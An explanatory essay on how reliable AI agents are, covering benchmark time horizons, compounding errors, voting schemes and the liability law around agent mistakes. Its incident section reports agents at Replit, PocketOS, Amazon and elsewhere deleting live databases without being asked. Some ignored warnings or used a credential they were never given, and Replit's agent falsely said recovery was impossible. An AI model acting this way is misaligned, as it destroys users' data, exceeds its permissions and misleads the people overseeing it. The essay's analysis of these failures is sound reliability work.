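Scholars also make mistakes with sources, even though they can look up what they cite. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 references in medical papers against the works cited. In 16.9 per cent of cases the source did not properly support the claim, and about half of these errors were major. The rate had not improved over time. Small errors in the reference itself, such as a wrong page number or a misspelt name, are more common. An earlier review by Wager and Middleton found them in a median of 38 per cent of references.

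People also occasionally cite works that don't exist. In 2017 the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing traced a paper called *The art of writing a scientific article*, which had nearly 400 citations. A publisher had made it up to show authors how to format a reference, and many had apparently left it in their reference lists by mistake.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI models probably hallucinate less than people but in more surprising ways, though he added that it depends on how one measures it. The claim that their errors are more surprising is easier to support. A scholar who misquotes usually names a real paper and gets its content wrong, whereas a lawyer's chatbot may invent the case, the judge and the quotation.

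Whether models hallucinate less than people depends on the task. When sources are available, the error rates look similar but do not show which is more reliable, because they measure different things. About 8 per cent of references in medical papers have major errors, as did 4.8 per cent of GPT-5's answers, but an answer may contain many claims, while a reference supports only one or a few. Without sources, hardly anyone could answer as many of Artificial Analysis's 3,000 questions as the leading models do. However, most people would admit that they didn't know, so they might well give fewer wrong answers than Claude Fable 5.1.

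An invented case is more alarming than a misquoted one but easier to catch, because a search shows that it doesn't exist. Errors about real sources take longer to find. In May 2025, lawyers defending Anthropic in a copyright suit admitted that Claude had given a real article the wrong title and authors while formatting a citation, and that their check had missed the errors. If better models stop inventing cases but still misstate what real ones decided, lawyers will have to read the decisions to find the errors. The major errors in medical papers had got past authors, reviewers and editors.

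## Long tasks, where small error rates add up

An agent that reconciles a year of invoices has hundreds of chances to make a mistake, while a chatbot that answers one factual question has only one. A wrong figure near the start can also spoil everything that follows. Even a small error rate per step can therefore make a long task very unlikely to come out right, unless something catches the errors along the way.

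### The compounding rule

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and every step has to be right. Its chance of completing n steps is then

success = pⁿ

At a success rate of 99 per cent per step, a 69-step task has about even odds of being completed without a failure, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50. In general, if p is the success rate per step, the odds are even at n = ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 0.69 divided by the failure rate when p is close to 1. Cutting the failure rate tenfold, for example from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, therefore allows a task about ten times as long at the same odds.

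| Reliability per step | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Steps at which success falls to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 1,005 |

A competent person gets a routine step right 99 to 99.9 per cent of the time, so by this rule they would complete a 700-step job correctly half the time at best. People do better than that mainly because they notice and repair many of their errors. If an agent with a 1 per cent error rate repairs nine in ten of its errors before they do damage, only 0.1 per cent of its steps end up wrong, and its chance of completing 69 steps correctly rises from 50 to 93 per cent.

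The rule also fails when errors come in clumps. An agent might get 1 per cent of its steps wrong because it cannot read the file format that one client in 100 uses. It would fail on that client's work and complete everyone else's, however long the tasks were. To find out how success falls with length, researchers have to give agents tasks of different lengths.

### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length. The agent's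 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80 per cent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced member of staff would need less. The 50 per cent success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

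Horizons have grown quickly. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the test has few very long tasks and the best models now solve most of the tasks in it.

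In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Measurement was still a problem in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities most relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

Some of the uncertainty comes from the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. METR's averages of human times also leave out people who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but changes the speed at which they double by less than 10 per cent. Human time is also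 an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AI. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so a model's horizon can grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

An employer who wants to hand over work without checking it would like to know the 99 per cent horizon, which METR does not publish. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. At that level, failures caused by a few faulty tasks could also outnumber the agent's real failures. METR expects the 99 per cent horizon to grow at a similar pace to the other two, but an employer cannot work out its length from that pace.

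### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to calculate it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. It is the compounding rule with minutes in place of steps, and it gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If T₅₀ is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

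success = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

so doubling the length squares the chance of success. To find the length at which success is q, solve for t:

t = T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5

For q = 0.99 this is 0.01005 / 0.6931, or about 1/69 of the 50 per cent horizon, which Ord rounds to 1/70. The same 69 appears in the table of steps, because one sixty-ninth of a task of length T₅₀ is equivalent to a step that succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent horizon is about a third of T₅₀, the 90 per cent horizon about a seventh, and the 99.9 per cent horizon about 1/700. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

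Ord also converted these ratios into waiting times. Horizons were doubling every seven months at the time, so the 99 per cent horizon should reach any given length about four years after the 50 per cent horizon does. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, should take about two more years.

The model fitted METR's first results roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. It predicted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 per cent horizon would be 0.32 times as long as its 50 per cent horizon, and METR measured a ratio of 0.25.

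A constant hazard fitted people's results less well. People who attempted METR's tasks succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the difference could arise because the human curve averages people of different ability, and the most able people account for most of the successes on the longest tasks.

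### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the time scale and κ sets how the hazard, the risk of failing at each moment, changes during the task. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1.

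Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. This suggests that a person who gets through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an agent stays at risk for longer. Newer and larger models had a much lower overall risk of failure, but nearly the same κ.

This persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concludes that agents do better on very long tasks than a half-life implies and worse on short ones. The 99 per cent horizon therefore shrinks. For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, the competing curves give very different answers:

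| Curve | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | For a 12-hour agent |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1/69 | 10 minutes |
| METR's type of curve, if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one | 1/99 | 7 minutes |
| Weibull with κ = 0.6 | about 1/1,160 | 37 seconds |

All three curves run close together in the middle of the data, where most of the tasks are. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and METR's curve the other seven. But a curve fitted to the middle of the range clearly should not be trusted at very high reliability. Ord calls 99 per cent horizons "deeply uncertain", and the human figures suggest that the Weibull curve is wrong at that level. With κ at 0.37 and a 50 per cent horizon of an hour and a half, people would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. Human reliability analysts have found people at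 least that reliable on steps that take several seconds.

The risk may only appear to fall. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1 per cent risk of failure per minute and the other half 10 per cent. The average risk in the first minute is 5.5 per cent. After half an hour, nearly all the surviving attempts are on the safer tasks, so the average has dropped to about 1.5 per cent, although no task has become safer. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it cannot be ruled out, because any Weibull curve with κ below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant risk, or even a rising one.

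Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task twice in a row is as likely as completing a two-hour task once, even if some tasks are harder than others. The length at which four attempts all succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. In METR's data, according to an analysis that Zhao cites, it is only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, that corresponds to a hazard that rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord concluded.

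Both conclusions assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts an hour. Zhao tested this in four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models, which did the same opening steps as part of a shorter or a longer exercise. Doubling the number of steps lowered the models' accuracy on the shared steps every time. The longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to account for much of the effect. The exercises were artificial, but they show that the compounding rule can also be too optimistic. The p in pⁿ can fall as n grows, and a developer who measures it on short tasks will then overestimate reliability on long ones.

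### Delegated work inside companies

Most office work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can be scored by computer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents do the research tasks that the company's staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated share of those tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

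| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Tasks in the second band are twice as long as those in the first, so if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, the October success rate would fall from 46 per cent in the first band to about 21 per cent (0.46 squared) in the second. The actual drop was smaller. The kind of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

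Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data and similar data from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. Extrapolating METR's trend to September gives a best 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam estimates that the horizon for real work is 133 times shorter at OpenAI, or about 12 minutes, and 177 times shorter at Google, or about 9 minutes.

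These multiples make the comparison look more precise than it is. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, well beyond the range where METR considers its measurements reliable. Staff may also give agents tasks that nobody could complete, and a few of those would greatly shorten an 80 per cent horizon while barely changing the 50 per cent one. But METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

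None of these figures measures how often a colleague would have completed the same tasks unaided. The research group Epoch AI came closer to a human comparison by giving six models some of its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees. The six included the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

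### The same task, five times over

An employee who can do a task once can usually do it again. Agents are less dependable, and Rabanser and colleagues measured by how much, using a consistency score that separates predictable agents from erratic ones. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require searching the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, rearranged the data or made tools fail. They used the results to calculate twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong) and safety.

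Researchers also summarise repeated runs with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If p is the success rate on a given task, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ, each averaged over the tasks.

| Agent | Average success | Consistency, average of (2p − 1)² | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 1 | 90% | 90% |
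| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 0.64 | 99.999% | 59% |
| Succeeds 99% of the time on every task | 99% | 0.96 | almost 100% | 95% |

Pass@k suits a mathematician who needs one valid proof and can recognise it, but an airline needs pass^k because every customer with the same request should get the right refund.

Reliability improved less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that large models vary more between runs because they have more ways to attempt a task. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when a request was reworded. Their stated confidence did become more accurate.

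The newest models also broke far fewer rules in the customer-service tests, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and propose treating any decline in safety as a reason to stop. They also want the standard to depend on who acts on the result. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but should not run unattended.

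Their conclusion rests on narrow evidence. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, which left 26, and each benchmark used only one set-up for turning a model into an agent. An AI model judged the safety violations. The consistency score also depends on ability more than it appears to, because an agent that nearly always succeeds must score close to 1, as the last row of the table shows. If the score stays flat while accuracy rises, this may be partly because models now sometimes solve tasks they used to fail every time, which is some progress. Critics can therefore argue that models would become reliable if they were capable enough. The study does not settle whether this has begun to happen, because its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

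Agents look less erratic in METR's data. Zhao cites a finding that repeated runs of a task all had the same outcome 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs had been independent. An agent's consistency evidently depends on the tasks as well as the model.

### Erratic and systematic errors

Erratic failure is a nuisance for an airline, but it may be less frightening than an agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve and tasks get longer. Its title comes from a theory that more intelligent beings behave less coherently, and that when an AI does harm, it will often be because it is a "hot mess" with no consistent aim.

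The paper splits a model's error over repeated runs into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats across runs, and variance is the part that changes. A model that picks the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question every time has only bias. The paper's measure of incoherence is the share of error due to variance. Failures that are mostly bias would look like the pursuit of a wrong objective, while failures that are mostly variance would look more like industrial accidents.

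The main finding is that the longer models spend reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that comes from variance, even when tasks are equally difficult. Model size had a less consistent effect. In an artificial test environment, bias fell faster than variance as models got larger, so variance came to make up most of the error.

This is somewhat reassuring about long tasks, but the measure is of little use for understanding rare misconduct. Suppose a run scores 0 if the agent behaves and 1 if it misbehaves, and e is the share of runs in which it misbehaves. The bias is then e and the variance is e(1 − e), so variance makes up a share of 1 − e of the error. Rarer failures therefore count as more incoherent, whatever their cause. An agent that deletes a customer's files in one run out of 1,000 would count as 99.9 per cent incoherent, even if it carefully planned and hid the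 deletion in that run.

Taking a majority vote across several runs can correct ordinary mistakes that vary from run to run, because different runs will seldom make the same one, but it can't correct mistakes that repeat across runs.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to keep errors from compounding on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Without voting, a model with 99.99 per cent accuracy per move would make about 105 errors on average.

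The system divides the task as finely as possible, so that each call to the model decides a single move and carries no long history. It discards any answer that shows signs of confusion. It also takes a vote on every move, asking the model repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

The effect of the vote can be worked out with a little algebra. Suppose the model gives the right move with probability p and one particular wrong move otherwise. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right move k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong move k ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This is true of every such pair, and so

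odds that the vote picks the right move = (p/(1 − p))ᵏ

If p is 99 per cent, the odds are 99 to 1 without a vote, and each vote added to the required lead multiplies them by 99.

| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 right moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |
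| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes only slightly more than four calls per move on average, because the model's answers seldom differ. With about four times as many calls, a task that was almost certain to fail becomes nearly certain to succeed. This is the exponential pattern that Barak hoped for in alignment. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without any errors.

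The algebra assumes that errors are independent between calls and that the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If the model chooses a wrong move 60 per cent of the time in one kind of position, voting with a lead of four lowers its chance of getting the move right from 40 to about 16 per cent, and more votes lower it further. A single such position is enough to ruin the solution. A different model might not share this tendency, but further copies of the same model will. This matters even more when the failures are break-ins instead of misplaced disks.

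The puzzle was also unusually easy to divide. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that its best procedure is well known, and a short conventional program could solve it. Every move depends only on the current position, and it is always clear whether two answers match. METR's long tasks are harder to divide. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could divide them among many people. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

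Most office work lies in between. Two drafts of a contract will almost never match word for word, so there are no identical answers to count, and a vote on which draft is better would depend as much on the voters' taste as on the drafts. But the rent, dates and names do have right answers. An agent could easily extract each of them several times and compare the results, and a lawyer could spend the time saved on the clauses.

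## Deleted databases, and who answers for the mistake

An agent that misplaces a disk in a puzzle can start again, but one that deletes a company's customer records may be unable to recover them. Since 2025, AI agents have deleted several systems that businesses depended on. Engineers made similar mistakes long before that, and some of their employers published detailed accounts. The cases show how such failures happen and who dealt with them, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody counts how often agents or engineers work on live databases without an accident.

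### Two engineers in 2017

GitLab hosts software projects for programmers. On the evening of 31 January 2017, its main database was overloaded and the standby copy had fallen behind. An engineer decided to empty the standby so it could copy everything afresh. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that the engineer emptied the main database by mistake. The engineer stopped a second or two after noticing, but about 300 gigabytes of data were already gone. In Reason's classification this was a slip, because the plan was right but the engineer carried it out on the wrong machine.

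GitLab had four ways to restore its data, but three of them did not work. The daily backup had been failing because of a mismatch between software versions, and a mail server had rejected the e-mails that should have warned the staff. Nobody had switched on the cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers. The standby database was already empty. The fourth was a set of snapshots made for testing, and an engineer happened to have taken one by hand six hours earlier. Users permanently lost six hours of changes, including about 5,000 projects and 700 new accounts.

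Four weeks later an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, mistyped a command. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer was authorised and was following an established procedure to remove a few servers from a billing system. The mistyped command removed many more, including servers that record where everything in Amazon's storage service is kept. For about two hours AWS could not update its public status page, which depended on the same service.

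### Eleven warnings in capital letters

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he spent more than 100 hours building an app with an agent from Replit, describing what he wanted in plain language. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. SaaStr says the agent had disregarded eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent could probably have left the data alone, and if so, this was an alignment failure.

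Replit had made the failure easy. Its apps used a single database for both experiments and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, and users could not enforce a freeze.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state, but the rollback worked when he tried it. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made this up or not known about the recovery options. The second explanation is plausible, because the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

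The agent's explanation of the deletion may also be unreliable. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent as saying it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. A language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible explanation, whether or not that explanation is correct.

### Kiro, and Amazon's reply

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers were using. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer running it. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but it did not for this one.

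Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error, "not AI". It said an engineer's role had the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one region in mainland China, and that no customer enquired about it. The newspaper also linked AI to a second outage. Amazon denied that this one had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

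Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have deleted the system. But comparing Kiro with an engineer requires knowing how often each would delete everything when faced with the same problem. Amazon told the newspaper it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no rates.

Both the agent's choice and the excessive permissions were necessary for the outage, so either can be called the cause. When an employee mistyped a command in 2017, AWS emphasised the tool's role, writing that it had "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly". Amazon blamed the user for the 2025 outage, in which an AI tool made the damaging choice.

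*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in a single week. According to Amazon, only one involved AI: an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026 an agent was working on a routine task in the company's test environment, using the coding tool Cursor and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's account of what followed:

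1. The agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume.
2. It searched for a key that would let it do this, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses.
3. The key also allowed deletions, so the agent used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data.
4. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database and its backups, and all of it was gone in nine seconds.

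The next morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and e-mails.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. In Reason's terms, the wrong guess was a mistake, and acting on it without permission was a violation.

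In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, responds to Crane's complaint that every Railway key had unlimited powers. He says that narrower keys existed, but admits that the company had not made the choice obvious. He also argues that agents have a poor sense of how much damage a command can do, and that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on. GitLab's engineer did stop and ask for help. At PocketOS, however, a single command did all the damage, so stopping would have saved nothing.

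Both men have a stake in how the story is told, as do Amazon, which sells Kiro, and Lemkin, who had publicly promoted his experiment. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

### How the agents and engineers compare

The table includes another case, from February 2026. Alexey Grigorev, who blogs as alexeyondata, explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed the system behind his online courses.

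| Incident | Service restored after | Data lost for good | Main change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, engineer | About 18 hours | Six hours of changes | Hourly snapshots and monitored backups |
| Amazon storage, engineer | Over 4 hours | None reported | The tool removes servers slowly and stops at a minimum |
| Replit, agent | Not stated | None | Separate databases for experiments and live data |
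| Kiro, agent | 13 hours, disputed by no one | None reported | A second person reviews access to live systems |
| Grigorev's courses, agent | 24 hours | None | The agent may no longer run commands |
| PocketOS, agent | About three days | None, apparently | Railway delays every deletion by 48 hours |

The engineers had sensible plans but made mistakes in carrying them out. The agents at Replit and PocketOS ran the commands they intended to run, but nobody had asked for the deletions. A clearer label on the screen might have helped GitLab's engineer, but it would have been less help with an agent that had already disregarded eleven warnings.

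Permissions were too broad in nearly every case, whether a person or an AI was acting. Grigorev's agent had recommended keeping a new project separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save $5 to $10 a month. He later let it clean up some duplicate files without checking its plan. It loaded an old inventory that listed the live platform and deleted everything on the list. He calls the incident his own fault.

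People were more useful than the agents after the accident. GitLab's staff published their working notes and streamed the repair on YouTube to as many as 5,000 viewers, and the engineer responsible voluntarily put their name in the notes. The staff had been badly wrong about their backups, but they found this out by checking. Replit's agent reported that no recovery was possible, and if Lemkin had believed it, he might have lost data that still existed. The PocketOS agent's account was more accurate, but an agent's confession is less useful than an employee's, because the employee will probably remember the incident for years, while another copy of the model will start its next task with no memory of it unless someone changes the model or its instructions.

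### Repairs around the model

Almost all the repairs were to the systems around the model, and none of the published accounts describes retraining a model to stop it deleting things. Replit also gave its agent access to the documentation on backups. GitLab took the same approach in 2017. Its list of 15 improvements includes tests of its backups and a named owner for data safety, but no retraining for the engineer. It wrote that it would rather make mistakes easy to recover from than stop its engineers from running certain commands.

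These repairs work by multiplication:

chance of lasting loss = chance of a destructive action × chance that nothing blocks it × chance that nothing can restore the data

With invented figures, suppose an agent tries to delete something important in one task in 10,000, permissions block nine attempts in ten, and backups fail one time in ten. Lasting losses then occur in one task in a million. The surroundings have added two nines without any change to the agent. The sum assumes that the second and third chances are measured in the situations where the earlier protections have failed. At PocketOS, the backups were in the volume that the agent deleted, so the event that made them necessary also removed them. (Railway eventually recovered the data from elsewhere.)

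Blocking one route can also leave others open. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent sent its command through an older interface that had no delay. Replit now prevents its agent from modifying live data directly, but when a user publishes an app, the agent's changes to the structure of the test database carry over to the live one and can remove data. Replit flags such changes and asks the user to approve them, so the last protection is a person checking work that is usually fine.

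Other companies have to learn the same lessons for themselves. In a later case, an agent reportedly wiped a finished season of a Swedish television show from a production server. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the loss at hundreds of days of work.

### Reasonable care

Courts have rules for deciding who pays when a person makes a mistake at work. The most common is negligence. People who owe others a duty of care must behave as a reasonably careful person would in their position, and must pay for the harm if they don't. The American judge Learned Hand put this into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

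B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Courts rarely calculate it, but it shows why the standard falls short of perfection. Suppose that each year one customer in 10,000 of a hosting company loses data through a mistaken deletion, at a cost of $50,000. That is an expected loss of $5 per customer. If a delay on deletions would prevent 99 per cent of these losses and costs $1 per customer, the company is negligent to leave it out. The remaining expected loss is 5 cents per customer, so the company need not spend another dollar to remove it.

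The standard is stricter about individual slips. An engineer who has worked flawlessly for years and then wipes the wrong server through inattention may still have been negligent. Courts generally do not accept the excuse that careful people have lapses too. Even if one error in 1,000 is normal for a person, someone can still be liable for that error.

The employer usually answers for an employee's mistake. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. It cannot avoid liability by showing that its staff are more reliable than average.

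An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot itself be negligent and no court can order it to pay. Air Canada tried to rely on this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the website correctly stated that they could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused to pay.

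Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect made the chatbot responsible for itself. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to trust it less than any other page. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

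The tribunal in *Moffatt* considered whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, not whether the chatbot was always right. Air Canada gave no evidence of how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but a passenger misled by an employee at the ticket desk could have expected the same result.

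It is harder to say what a company should have foreseen when its agents act on their own. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit is suing OpenAI in California over a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, arguing that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may see an AI's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

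### Defective products

Product liability is stricter on manufacturers, because an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. Courts can presume a defect if, for example, the manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, or the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

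A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider the product's foreseeable uses and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. This standard is again lower than perfection. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, and manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may restrict that defence.

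The directive would not have helped most of the victims described here, even if they had been in Europe. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. PocketOS and SaaStr are companies that lost business data, so their claims would depend mainly on their contracts, and software contracts often limit what the supplier has to pay. Crane mentions another Cursor user who asked for help finding duplicate articles and watched the agent delete a dissertation and personal files. A European student in that position might have a claim.

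### Should a machine be judged like the worker it replaces?

The two sets of rules can treat the same accident differently. A human driver who hits a pedestrian despite taking reasonable care is not negligent, but if a machine does the same, its manufacturer may be liable without having been careless. Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, argues in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that this difference discourages companies from replacing people with machines even when the machines are safer.

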